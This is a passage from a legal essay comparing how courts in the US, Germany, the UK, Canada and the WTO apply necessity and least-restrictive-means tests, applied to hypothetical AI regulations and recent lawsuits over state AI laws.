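The test left out most of what the people affected would have noticed. A higher purchase age stops a 19-year-old from buying cigarettes, a tax takes money from smokers, and plain packaging takes a valuable brand from a manufacturer. An earlier case that tobacco companies brought in Australia's High Court centred on the loss of their trade marks. They lost in 2012 because the government had not acquired any property from them. The McCabe Centre, an Australian legal centre that works on cancer prevention, explains in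 its guide to the WTO case that the Appellate Body also rejected the industry's broad view of intellectual property.

AI measures would be less likely to restrict trade equally. Australia wanted people to consume less of the product, whereas a government that wants to keep untested models from the public can still allow tested ones to be sold freely. A licensing rule keeps a foreign developer's model out until the authority approves it, and a deployment restriction keeps it from most customers. A domestic pause on training does not restrict imports, and might increase them because domestic rivals would have nothing new to sell. A trade panel could therefore find the pause the least restrictive of the three, although it is the harshest for domestic developers. It is uncertain whether a panel would apply this exact test, because the test covers goods and a hosted AI model would probably fall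 under the WTO's separate agreement on services.

### Speakers and listeners in American law

American courts that apply the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, count a different kind of loss. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that it chose the least restrictive means. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court compared two ways of keeping pornography from children, a federal law that punished commercial websites for posting it without checking visitors' ages and filtering software on home computers. The majority considered filters less restrictive because adults without children could read what they liked without identifying themselves, and publishers faced no criminal penalties. The majority compared the effects on what people could say and read, and the money parents might spend on filters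 played little part.

Courts apply a weaker test when a law is not aimed at content. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed a law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law, saying that the government did not have to use the means least restrictive of speech. More than 170 million Americans used the app, so even a burden on that many listeners does not guarantee a full necessity test.

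Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect AI research at universities, and probably research at companies too, though perhaps less strongly. If a rule barred a university laboratory and a company's research team from publishing the same finding, a court might therefore give the laboratory's loss more weight. Mark and Scher also think the amendment protects what people write with the help of a language model but gives the model itself no speech rights.

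The pause could rank as the mildest measure here as well, since a judge might treat publishing weights as speech but not training. A limit on users might also burden speech by keeping people from reading or writing with the model. The developer could argue that the pause deprives the public of new models, but a judge may find that effect too remote from anyone's speech.

### American law and foreigners abroad

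Foreigners outside the United States have even less legal protection. In 2003, Congress required organisations receiving federal money for work against HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several American organisations objected that this would alienate people they were trying to help, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the condition violated their freedom of speech.

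These organisations often worked through foreign affiliates, which still had to adopt the policy. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court held by five votes to three that the affiliates had no First Amendment claim. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution, and that the affiliates could not claim the American organisations' rights because a separately incorporated organisation is a separate legal person.

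Justice Stephen Breyer objected that the case was about the Americans' own speech. The foreign affiliates shared the Americans' names and logos, so the public would hear one organisation contradicting itself. Kavanaugh replied that nobody had forced the Americans to work with foreign affiliates, and that they could publicly disagree with the policy. Breyer's view of how the public would understand the message seems more realistic. But both opinions treated the foreign groups' own loss as irrelevant, since Breyer would have ruled for them only because of the harm to Americans.

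A law that restricts a foreigner's speech can still burden an American who wants to hear it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court protected the rights of the American addressee, so it did not have to decide whether the foreign publisher had any.

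A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights would be in a similar position. If Congress prohibited American websites from hosting them, the company could not rely on the First Amendment from abroad, but a university laboratory in Ohio that wanted to study the model might have a claim. But if a licensing rule delays an American model, a student in Nairobi who was waiting for it has no First Amendment claim, and American listeners have no reason to bring one on her behalf.

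### The German judgment on foreign surveillance

Germany's Federal Intelligence Service intercepted the communications of foreigners abroad under a 2016 law. The law's drafters had assumed that German fundamental rights did not apply to these foreigners. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them foreign citizens, challenged the law. The federal government argued that the complainants could not invoke these rights, but the German Federal Constitutional Court (2020) ruled that they could.

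The judges began with Article 1(3) of the German constitution, which makes fundamental rights binding on the legislature, the executive and the courts. It contains no exception for what the state does abroad. Applying German rights to Germany's own agents does not infringe another country's sovereignty, because it gives Germany no power over that country. The judges also considered the constitution's commitment to universal human rights and the growing importance of surveillance across borders. If fundamental rights applied only inside Germany, the state could use its technical reach to act against people abroad without being bound by those rights.

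Kavanaugh considered who the claimant was and where, whereas the German judges considered whose agents were interfering. Under the German approach, courts can review German state action wherever the affected foreigner is.

The judgment covers only privacy of telecommunications and freedom of the press, as rights against interference by the state, and leaves open how far other rights extend abroad. It also allows the level of protection to differ. The intelligence service may conduct broad surveillance of foreigners abroad without specific suspicion, subject to strict conditions and independent oversight, but it may not do this to people in Germany. The legislature must provide for the removal of data about Germans and people in Germany. The Court let the defective rules stay in force until the end of 2021 so that parliament could replace them.

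If a German agency collected foreign users' conversations with a chatbot, a court could count their loss of privacy under this judgment. The same reasoning would not apply to a German licensing rule that merely led a developer to delay a model abroad, because the state would not interfere with foreign users' communications.

Foreign developers also have less protection than German ones. The freedom to pursue an occupation, at stake in the *Pharmacy* case, is worded as a right of "all Germans". EU citizens receive equivalent protection, but other foreigners have to rely on a weaker, more general freedom of action. Companies based outside the EU generally can't invoke the substantive fundamental rights. In 2018, the Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by the American law firm Jones Day, whose Munich office prosecutors had searched, because the firm was not a domestic legal person. An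 American AI developer might do better to sue through a German subsidiary.

Lower protection abroad could also change a combined ranking. Suppose a court counts each foreign point as a fraction *f* of a domestic one. The totals are then 16 + 4*f* for licensing, 15 + 6*f* for the deployment restriction and 17 + *f* for the pause. The deployment restriction has the lowest total if *f* is below 0.4, and the pause has the lowest if *f* is above 0.4. German judges do not calculate like this, but a court that gives burdens on foreigners a low weight may still rank measures as if it ignored them.

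### The "minimally burdensome" order

American politicians have used similar language without creating a necessity test. President Donald Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, declares a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework".

The order indicates whose burdens the president had in mind, but not how to measure them. It states that American AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation, and that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. It also expresses concern about laws that might unconstitutionally force developers or deployers (businesses that use AI systems) to disclose information. It does not mention open-source researchers. It describes foreign actors as "adversaries" in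 a race, so a burden on them might count in a measure's favour.

The public appears mainly as people for the framework to protect. Trump asked for a framework that would keep children safe, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, but he did not say how well it has to do any of this. Unless the options being compared must be equally effective, the least burdensome one for developers is no regulation.

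"Minimally burdensome" could still be useful as a political instruction to prefer one national rule to fifty state rules. A company that sells nationwide would probably save money, provided the national rule were no stricter than the state rules it replaced, but a company that sells only in Colorado would gain nothing from avoiding the other forty-nine states' laws.

The order's methods could burden people who have nothing to do with AI. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme. He also asked agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. If a state lost funding because it regulated chatbots, even residents who had never used one might lose a service.

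In the order, Trump told his advisers that their proposed legislation should not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. That exemption covers only the proposed legislation, and a separate part of the order creates a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also gives nobody an enforceable right against the government, so a developer can't use it to ask a judge to strike down a state law for being more than minimally burdensome. The Justice Department needs some other legal ground, such as interference with interstate commerce, and *National Pork* made that argument harder.

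### State AI laws in court

The attorney general set up the task force in a Justice Department memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeats the order's wording about companies and start-ups. Three months later, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado over a law that required developers and deployers to take steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI helped to make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

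The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, though Axios could not confirm that the task force was responsible.

xAI argued that the law violated developers' freedom of speech. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) added a different argument, based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex, but it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument relies on possible losses to applicants whom a diversity programme would disadvantage, although the officials quoted in the announcement talked mostly about AI companies and national competitiveness. Applicants whom a biased system might reject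 were not parties, and depended on Colorado to defend the law for them.

No judge had to compare those losses. xAI, Colorado and the Justice Department jointly asked for a delay because the legislature might change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the court then suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on an injunction. Colorado soon repealed the disputed provision. The law firm Jenner & Block suggested in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the administration might turn to litigation more often because it had failed to override state laws through Congress.

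The administration also pursued the issue through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. In a policy statement proposed in July, the FTC (2026) said that companies might deceive consumers if they distorted an AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. It also said that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed the provision the FTC criticised.

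The proposal could give developers a new burden. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer whom Stateline interviewed, thinks companies could face claims over how they adjust their models. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would judge which answers are accurate enough, and regards this as a prior restraint on speech. It also says the agency can't override state laws that Congress has left in place. If Thompson is right, a policy meant to free companies from state rules could replace those rules with federal supervision of what the companies' models say.

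Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs gave a judge more reason to consider people who were not parties to the lawsuit. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

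On 4 September, the judge refused to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge also held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. American courts weigh both when deciding whether to suspend a law before trial, so the interests of people who might appear in fake nude images counted at that stage, even though those people were not parties to the case. The judge did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed.

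In California, xAI also failed to get an injunction against a law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. The state has asked a federal appeals court to uphold that decision, arguing that transparency helps the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Despite the executive order, states were regulating AI more and more six months after Trump signed it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

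### The case for counting only the claimant

xAI brought all three of these cases. If the courts eventually compare the state laws with milder alternatives, they could look only at what each law costs xAI. There are good reasons for a court to limit itself in this way.

Rights belong to persons, so a researcher whom the state forbids to publish has a complaint that is not answered by showing that the ban saves other people some money. Under the necessity test, she can argue that the government could have achieved its aim without forbidding her to publish. If the court added up everyone's burdens, she could lose simply because many other people each gained a little.

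Courts also learn the facts from the litigants. A developer can produce its accounts and answer questions about them, but nobody in court may know what the alternative would cost clinics. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts are badly suited to "polycentric" problems, in which every decision changes the terms of several others. Choosing among AI measures is a problem of this kind. A legislature can hold hearings with all four parties and adjust the bill until most of them accept it, but a judge usually has to rule for one side.

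Counting only the claimant also spares the court from having to weigh a developer's delay against a patient's privacy.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that other persons have rights too. The researcher can fairly say that the state should not have done this to her if there was another way. But if the alternative was to do something worse to someone else, the state can cite that person's rights in reply. The claim that rights belong to persons therefore explains why a court must listen to the claimant, but not why it should ignore everyone else.

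Counting only the challenger's burden can also leave the legislature with no measure it may lawfully adopt. Suppose it adopts licensing. A developer sues and wins because licensing burdens it by 6 points and the deployment restriction would burden it by only 3. The legislature then adopts the deployment restriction, but a clinic sues and wins because that burdens it by 7 points and licensing would burden it by only 2. If the legislature tries the pause, the developer sues and wins again. A measure can survive suits from every party only if it is the mildest for all of them, and none of the three measures is.

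A court could try to avoid this by exempting only the party that sued. That works if the party poses no risk, as when a law against dangerous models also covers a harmless translation program. But if a frontier developer is exempt, the measure no longer achieves its aim, because that developer's models are the ones the legislature wanted to test.

If the measure fails the necessity test, the court never reaches the balancing step, where defenders of the approach might say other people's burdens are counted. The losses that the alternative would impose on clinics or researchers then go unexamined, even if they are much larger than the claimant's savings.

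Not everyone will sue, so the outcome depends on who can. A large developer with ten points at stake can pay lawyers for years. Millions of users who each lose a little have no reason to bring a case, and the volunteers in the opening example were worried about having to hire even one lawyer. Foreign actors may have no claim at all. If judges repeatedly count only the claimant's burden, legislators will learn to prefer measures that burden people who don't go to court.

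American courts have some ways to consider people who are not parties to a case. Outside groups can file briefs, and under the *overbreadth* doctrine a court may strike down a law because it restricts too much protected speech by others, even if the state could lawfully apply it to the claimant. xAI made an overbreadth argument in Minnesota. The doctrine can help absent speakers who share the claimant's objection, but it is less useful to people who would be hurt by the alternative the claimant prefers. A small developer might want Minnesota to punish people who make fake nude images rather than ban the tools, so that it can keep publishing image tools. Someone whose photographs are used to make those images might prefer the ban, because finding the people responsible afterwards would not undo the humiliation.

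## How courts treat an alternative that moves the burden to someone else

A *burden-shifting alternative* is a measure that relieves the complaining party by burdening someone else. The small developer who wants Minnesota to keep image tools legal and punish people who misuse them is proposing one. Litigants have proposed such alternatives in disputes over curfews, whisky, cable television and beef, and courts have no common way of handling them. Some refuse to call the alternative milder, some accept it, and others find a reason not to compare the two measures.

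Suppose a developer challenges a licence and argues that the state could instead let developers release their models freely, provided that every user proves who they are. Suppose too that both measures are equally effective at keeping dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. With invented scores, the burden profiles might look like this:

| Measure | Developers | Open-source researchers | Users | Foreign actors |
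|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Identity checks | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The checks relieve developers of four points and researchers of five, but they cost users four.

### Disqualifying the alternative

In April 2021 the German parliament passed a pandemic "emergency brake". It took effect in any city or district where the seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row. Members of a household could then meet only one person from outside it, plus that person's young children, and most people had to stay indoors between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

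The Federal Constitutional Court upheld both rules in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021). Under its necessity test, an equally effective alternative counts against a measure only if it intrudes less on the person whose right is at stake and "would not impose greater burdens on third parties or the general public".

Some complainants argued that parliament should have regulated other areas, such as workplaces, more strictly and left private meetings alone. The judges replied that this would have shifted burdens onto third parties, so it was not a milder measure in the constitutional sense. They also rejected police checks on private gatherings at night as an alternative to the curfew, but for a different reason. The police would have had to enter people's homes, which would have restricted fundamental rights at least as much.

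The third-party rule is close to dominance. If b(i, M) is the burden of measure M on party i, then M fails when some equally effective N satisfies both of these conditions:

- b(claimant, N) < b(claimant, M)
- b(i, N) ≤ b(i, M) for every other party i

The only difference from ordinary dominance is that the claimant must be among those who gain. The rule's wording also allows a looser reading, in which a court compares the combined burden on all third parties, so relief for one can offset a loss for another.

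In 2003 the German court applied the same idea to money when it reviewed a duty on employers to top up the pay of women on maternity leave. It held that merely moving a cost to someone else does not make a measure milder.

In the pandemic case, the Federal Constitutional Court considered the distribution of burdens again at the balancing step. Many restrictions applied at once, which made each one harder to bear. But the court thought this effect was limited, because parliament had spread the burden over many areas of life so that no single group would carry too much of it. The court also observed that the contact limits left people more company than isolation or quarantine would have, although the limits affected far more people.

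They could not easily have made that second observation under the third-party rule. A mild limit on millions of people burdens most of them more than a quarantine of a few thousand others does. A court that applied the rule strictly would therefore never call the mild limit less restrictive, however much it relieved the people in quarantine.

The rule also favours whichever party the legislature spared. If the legislature had chosen identity checks first, a user could not defeat them by proposing a licence, because the licence burdens developers more. A court would therefore find either measure "necessary" if the legislature had chosen it first.

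The developer who proposes identity checks loses on the strict reading, because users' burden would rise from 2 to 6, but wins on the looser reading, because the combined burden on the other three parties would fall from 14 to 13.

### Redefining the aim

A court can also reject a burden-shifting alternative by describing the aim in a way that the alternative doesn't achieve. Scotland passed a law in 2012 that let ministers set a minimum price for alcohol, which they planned to fix at 50 pence per unit. Producers of whisky, other spirits and wine sued. EU law, which then applied in Scotland, allowed a government to restrict trade between member states to protect health, but only if no measure less restrictive of trade would work as well. The producers proposed a higher tax on alcohol instead.

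The case reached the UK Supreme Court in *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017). The judges assumed that a tax would restrict trade less than a minimum price, because the government had not shown otherwise. They then had to decide whether the tax would work as well.

Researchers at the University of Sheffield modelled both measures and estimated that the minimum price would eventually prevent 117 deaths a year among people who drank at "hazardous" levels (more than 21 units a week for men and 14 for women) or "harmful" ones (more than 50 for men and 35 for women). Alcohol taxes would have to rise by 28 per cent to prevent as many deaths across both groups, and by 36 per cent to match the minimum price's effect on deaths among harmful drinkers alone.

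The government had described its aim as reducing consumption "in a targeted way", and Lord Mance, with whom the other six judges agreed, treated "targeted" as the key word. If the aim had simply been to prevent deaths among heavy drinkers, the minimum price should have failed, because a 28 per cent tax rise would have been equally effective and restricted trade less.

He read it as covering two things. The first was whose health the law protected. Heavy drinkers in poor areas suffer most from alcohol and buy a lot of the cheapest drink. The model predicted that under the minimum price, harmful drinkers in poverty would drink 681 fewer units a year and other harmful drinkers 181 fewer. A tax with the same total effect on deaths would do less for the poorest group.

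The second consideration was the effect on moderate drinkers. The 28 per cent tax rise would make them spend £17 more a year on alcohol, compared with £2 more under the minimum price. Lord Mance held that the Scottish Parliament had not aimed to reduce drinking as far as possible regardless of the consequences for others. The tax therefore failed to achieve the law's targeted aim, so its advantage for trade did not matter.

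The first point is a real difference in effectiveness. The second is a burden on third parties, and the UK Supreme Court counted avoiding it as part of the aim. Aidan O'Neill, the producers' lawyer, objected that sparing moderate drinkers a tax does not protect anyone's health, which was the only ground on which the government could justify the restriction. Lord Mance accepted the premise but thought the objection misplaced, because a government pursuing health may also consider the burdens it imposes.

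That answer is reasonable, but it has no obvious limit. Any government can say that it wanted to achieve its aim without burdening a particular group, and any alternative that burdens the group then counts as ineffective. Lord Mance had some protection against this because a memorandum published with the original bill had already rejected a tax for its effect on moderate drinkers. But he weakened that protection by letting the government refine its aim with research from 2016, four years after the law passed.

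The comparison of spending also leaves out where the money goes. Tax revenue pays for public services, while sellers keep the extra money from a minimum price. A court that counted the £17 as a burden on moderate drinkers should also have considered what they might get back through those services.

Lord Mance was just as reluctant to weigh the law's benefits against the harm to trade. He called health and the market's interests "essentially incomparable values" and doubted that a court should ever decide that the lives saved were not worth the disruption. The court therefore upheld the minimum price without deciding whether taking £17 from a moderate drinker matters more than a French winemaker's lost sales.

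A legislature could defeat the developer's proposal in the same way if it had said from the start that it wanted to stop misuse without making ordinary people identify themselves. If it first mentioned users' privacy after the developer sued, a court should be more suspicious.

### Accepting the shift

American judges have often accepted an alternative that moves the burden to someone else, because they ask only how much each measure restricts the right in question. A 1996 law required cable operators to block sexually explicit channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., because imperfect scrambling sometimes let pictures or sound leak through. Complete blocking was expensive, so most operators showed the channels only at night, even though households watched 30 to 50 per cent of their adult programmes before 10 p.m.

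Another section of the same law let any subscriber ask the operator to block a channel free of charge. In *United States et al. v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc* (2000), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was the less restrictive measure, provided that operators told subscribers about it. Under that measure, Playboy could broadcast all day to people who wanted to watch.

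The alternative, voluntary blocking, moved work to parents. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who sponsored the stricter rule, had objected that it put "the burden of action on the subscriber, not the cable company". Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that some inconvenience to consumers was no reason to reject the alternative, and that judges should not presume that informed parents would fail to act.

Fewer than 0.5 per cent of subscribers asked for blocking in the fourteen months when blocking on request was the only federal rule in force. This might have meant that blocking didn't work, that nobody had told parents about it, or that few of them were worried. Kennedy wrote that "the tie goes to free expression", because the government had to prove the first explanation and could not.

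The government also argued that Playboy would still end up bearing the burden. If enough households asked for blocking devices, the cost would exceed what operators earned from the channel, and they would drop it. The US Supreme Court found no evidence that so many households would ask, and noted that Playboy was willing to pay for the blocking.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent concerned the children whose parents would not act. He wrote that at least five million American children were at home without supervision each week, and that a rule that relies on parents does little for them. On this view, the alternative was not equally effective because the majority had moved part of the burden to the children the law was supposed to protect.

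*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) was about costs. Federal rules required employers' health plans to cover twenty kinds of contraceptive. The owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected to four of them on religious grounds. A 1993 statute forbids the federal government to substantially burden religious practice unless it uses the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest. The Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four.

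Justice Samuel Alito suggested that the government could pay for the contraceptives. He relied mainly on an existing arrangement for religious charities, in which the insurer paid instead of the employer. Officials expected insurers to break even, because contraceptives cost less than pregnancies. Alito said the arrangement's effect on the company's female employees would be "precisely zero".

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed that the alternative would leave the employees unharmed. She argued that if the government paid, women would have to find out about a new programme and sign up for it, and some would go without. She also asked what would limit the argument, since the government could in principle pay for anything, including the minimum wage of workers whose employer had a religious objection to paying it. Alito accepted that courts must consider burdens on third parties, but he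 would not let the government defeat every religious objection by pointing to somebody who benefits from the rule.

In *Korea – Beef* (2000), the WTO's Appellate Body moved a burden from traders to the state. South Korea required small shops to choose between selling domestic and imported beef, so that they couldn't pass off cheaper imported beef as Korean. About 5,000 shops chose imported beef and about 45,000 chose domestic. The Appellate Body held that Korea could have relied on ordinary policing, with inspections, record-keeping and fines. When Korea objected that this would take a lot of money and staff, the Appellate Body answered that the government normally pays for enforcement, and that Korea had shifted the cost to imported goods and the shops that sold them.

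This is nearly the opposite of the German maternity decision. The Korean judges started from the view that the state should bear the cost, so they did not object to an alternative that returned it to the state. The German judges started from a law that placed the cost on employers. Whether an alternative "moves" a burden depends on who should have borne it, and judges can't decide that with the necessity test alone.

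Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, raises a more general problem in *When "less restrictive means" are more restrictive of other interests* (The Volokh Conspiracy): an alternative that restricts speech less may burden other interests more. In *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising alcohol prices partly because the state could have used taxes, minimum prices or limits on how much each person could buy. These don't restrict speech, but taxes and minimum prices burden poor people most, and a purchase limit requires the state to track what everyone buys. Volokh doesn't say the case was wrongly decided. He suggests that its reasoning may hold if burdens on speech are worse in kind than the others, but the Court would then need to defend that ranking of rights, and calling the alternatives "less restrictive" doesn't defend it.

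Both developers and users have speech rights, and in *Ashcroft* the Supreme Court preferred filters partly because they let adults read without identifying themselves. A court that considered only the developer's freedom to publish would overlook this burden on users, accept identity checks as the less restrictive alternative, and strike down the licence.

### Lowering the demand

Canadian courts often avoid choosing between groups by deferring more to the legislature. In *Edwards Books* (1986), Ontario shopkeepers challenged a law that closed most shops on Sundays. The law let small shops open on Sunday if they had closed on Saturday, which helped Jewish owners and others who rested on Saturday, but it did not exempt larger shops. The obvious alternative was to exempt every owner who observed a Saturday sabbath.

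Chief Justice Brian Dickson saw that this would relieve the owners of larger shops but deprive their employees of a shared day off with their families. He asked whether the law restricted religious freedom as little as was *reasonably* possible, and upheld the law. He warned that the Canadian Charter of Rights should not become "an instrument of better situated individuals to roll back legislation" that helps the less fortunate. Justice Bertha Wilson would have extended the exemption to every Saturday observer.

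*Irwin Toy* (1989) supplied a theory for this approach. Quebec had banned advertising aimed at children under thirteen, and a toy company proposed milder rules such as the advertising industry's own code. Three of the five judges upheld the ban. They held that when a legislature mediates between competing groups, it needs only a reasonable basis for thinking it has restricted the right as little as possible. When the state acts as the individual's sole opponent, as in most criminal cases, judges can be stricter. Canadian courts have since described the test as whether a law falls within a "range of reasonable alternatives".

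The distinction fits burden-shifting alternatives well, because they always involve competing groups. But almost every law does too. A murder trial sets the state against the accused, for example, but the law of murder also protects victims. A government lawyer can therefore describe nearly any restriction as mediation, so the judges who struck down Canada's tobacco advertising ban in *RJR-MacDonald* warned that deference must not relieve the government of its duty to justify the law.

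The European Court of Human Rights sometimes lowers the demand in another way, by requiring officials only to consider a milder measure. Lavrysen describes a 2018 judgment about a Hungarian trade union. The police had refused to let 50 to 100 people demonstrate beside the road to Budapest airport because they feared it would disrupt traffic. Allowing the demonstration might have shifted some inconvenience to drivers, but the judges didn't decide how much delay drivers should accept. They found a violation mainly because the police had banned the demonstration without looking for another arrangement, although three dissenting judges pointed out that the police had suggested another place.

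In the United States, whether a law must use the least restrictive means depends on the level of scrutiny. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires many pornographic websites to verify that their visitors are adults. Website operators argued that filtering software on children's devices, which parents would have had to install, would restrict adults less. Similar arguments had succeeded in *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*.

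This time six justices applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. Under that standard a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive means. The majority therefore upheld age verification without having to decide whether filters were less restrictive. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two others, thought the law might well have passed the stricter test. She objected that Texas should have had to show that it couldn't protect children equally well while burdening adults less.

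In Canada, the government would have to show that the licence fell within the range of reasonable choices. That would be easier because identity checks would place a burden of four points on users. An American court applying intermediate scrutiny could uphold the licence even if it agreed that the checks were less restrictive.

### Postponing the question to balancing

If an alternative fails the necessity test, a court can still use it at the balancing step. From January 2022, Germany required a vet's prescription to treat a pet with human homeopathic remedies, even though people could buy the same remedies for themselves without one. Animal healers who used almost nothing else could hardly continue working.

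*Prescription requirement for the use of human non-prescription homeopathic remedies in animals* (2022), a press release from the Federal Constitutional Court, reports that the court found the requirement both suitable and necessary. Vets diagnose illness better than healers, so no milder rule would have protected animals quite as well. The court still struck down the requirement for animals other than livestock at the balancing step, because the risk was already low and the legislature could lower it further by making healers prove that they knew when to call a vet.

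This is the 2022 ruling that Borowski quotes on slightly less effective alternatives. A headnote in its full text, the Federal Constitutional Court's *§ 50 Abs 2 TAMG partiell verfassungswidrig und nichtig* (2022), adds that a legislature should, where possible, soften very severe restrictions through exemptions, transition periods or compensation.

The healers themselves would have had to take the proposed test of knowledge, so it would not have moved a burden to a bystander. But a less effective alternative moves a risk to those the law protects, in this case animals. A healer who has passed the test may still miss an illness that a vet would have caught. The judges accepted that risk partly because the legislature tolerated it elsewhere, by letting people without training treat pets with herbal medicine or with homeopathic products made for animals.

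A court could treat a burden on bystanders the same way. It would uphold the licence at the necessity step and then, at the balancing step, weigh the burden the checks would spare developers and researchers against the burden they would place on users. Alexy's footnote requires this approach when an alternative harms a third interest.

Some of the difficulty remains, because the court still has to compare privacy with the freedom to publish. It now does this while also weighing the law's benefits, so a reader may be unable to tell which comparison decided the case. But the court doesn't have to name one measure as less restrictive. It can find the licence excessive because the burden could have been greatly reduced with little sacrifice, and leave the legislature to decide how to reduce it.

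The developer could use identity checks as evidence that the licence is excessive, but they would not be enough to defeat it. The developer would have a better chance if the state already accepted the same risk from similar products without requiring a licence.

### When the alternative burdens more people and relieves nobody

American courts have sometimes struck down a law because the government could have restricted *more* people. *More Restrictive Alternatives* (Coenen, 2017) collects these decisions and defines restrictiveness in a way that closely resembles dominance. One law is more restrictive than another if it treats at least one regulated party worse and none better. Coenen counts only what the law formally requires of the people it regulates, so cleaner air for the neighbours does not make a pollution rule less restrictive.

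Identity checks and the licence are hard to classify under this definition. If the law orders developers to check their users, formally only developers are regulated, and the users who have to show their passports are left out of the comparison. Coenen presents the definition as a choice made for clarity, not as a claim about which interests matter. A court that adopted it for the necessity test would be deciding which interests count.

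In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), a city prohibited "fighting words", insults likely to provoke violence, but only if they concerned race, colour, creed, religion or gender. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because a ban not limited to those topics would have served the city's purpose. The ban on picketing outside homes in *Carey v. Brown* (1980) exempted labour disputes, although a labour picket disturbs residents just as much. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a town strictly limited signs giving directions to events but allowed much larger ideological signs.

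An ordinary necessity test could not produce these results. The harsher alternative would not have helped the claimants and would have made other people worse off. Justice William Rehnquist complained in *Carey* that "the State would fare better by adopting more restrictive means".

Coenen finds two explanations. The harsher alternative may show that the government didn't need to discriminate, because it could have achieved its aim by treating everyone alike. It may also show that the government was insincere about its aim. A city that bans noisy political rallies but permits noisier sports rallies probably cares about something other than noise. The German judges used a similar argument when they noted that untrained people could treat pets with herbs.

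These explanations need a limit, or a court could condemn every law that leaves something legal. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on campaigning near polling places that didn't cover other kinds of solicitation, since there was no evidence that those led to electoral abuse. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), it let Florida forbid judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, even by letter, while their campaign committees could still ask. The justices thought a personal request from a judge raised a different problem from a committee's request. Coenen concludes that the Court has no consistent account of when a harsher alternative matters.

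If the licence requirement covered only open-weight models and exempted equally dangerous hosted ones, the developer could use this reasoning to challenge it. But if the developer won, the legislature might just extend the requirement to hosted models, and the win would not make identity checks any more likely.

### Which techniques rank the measures

The techniques differ most clearly when two parties sue in turn. Suppose the legislature adopts the licence and the developer proposes identity checks instead. In a second case, the legislature adopts the checks and a user proposes the licence. Assume the user's right gets the same protection as the developer's.

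| Technique | Does the court rank the two measures? | Developer challenges the licence | User challenges the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party rule, strict reading | No, because neither dominates | Licence survives | Checks survive |
| Third-party rule, looser reading | Sometimes | Licence fails | Checks survive |
| Redefined aim | No | Licence survives | Checks survive |
| Accepted shift | Yes, by the claimant's burden | Licence fails | Checks fail |
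| Lower demand | No | Licence probably survives | Checks probably survive |
| Postponement to balancing | Not at the necessity step | Depends on the weighing | Depends on the weighing |

On the looser reading, the checks survive the user's challenge because replacing them with the licence would raise the combined burden on the other three parties from 9 to 18. This is the only row with a consistent preference for one measure, but it depends on adding up burdens across parties. The result could change if a point of burden on a user counted for more than a point on a researcher.

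If courts accept an alternative that moves the burden to someone else, they can rank every measure by its burden on each claimant. But the two claimants' rankings conflict, so a legislature could lose both cases. American courts reduce this risk by protecting some rights more strongly than others. If the developer has a constitutional right to publish and the user has only an interest in convenience, the court applies a weaker test when the user sues, and the checks on users survive. The court then decides the case by ranking the rights, before it compares any burdens.

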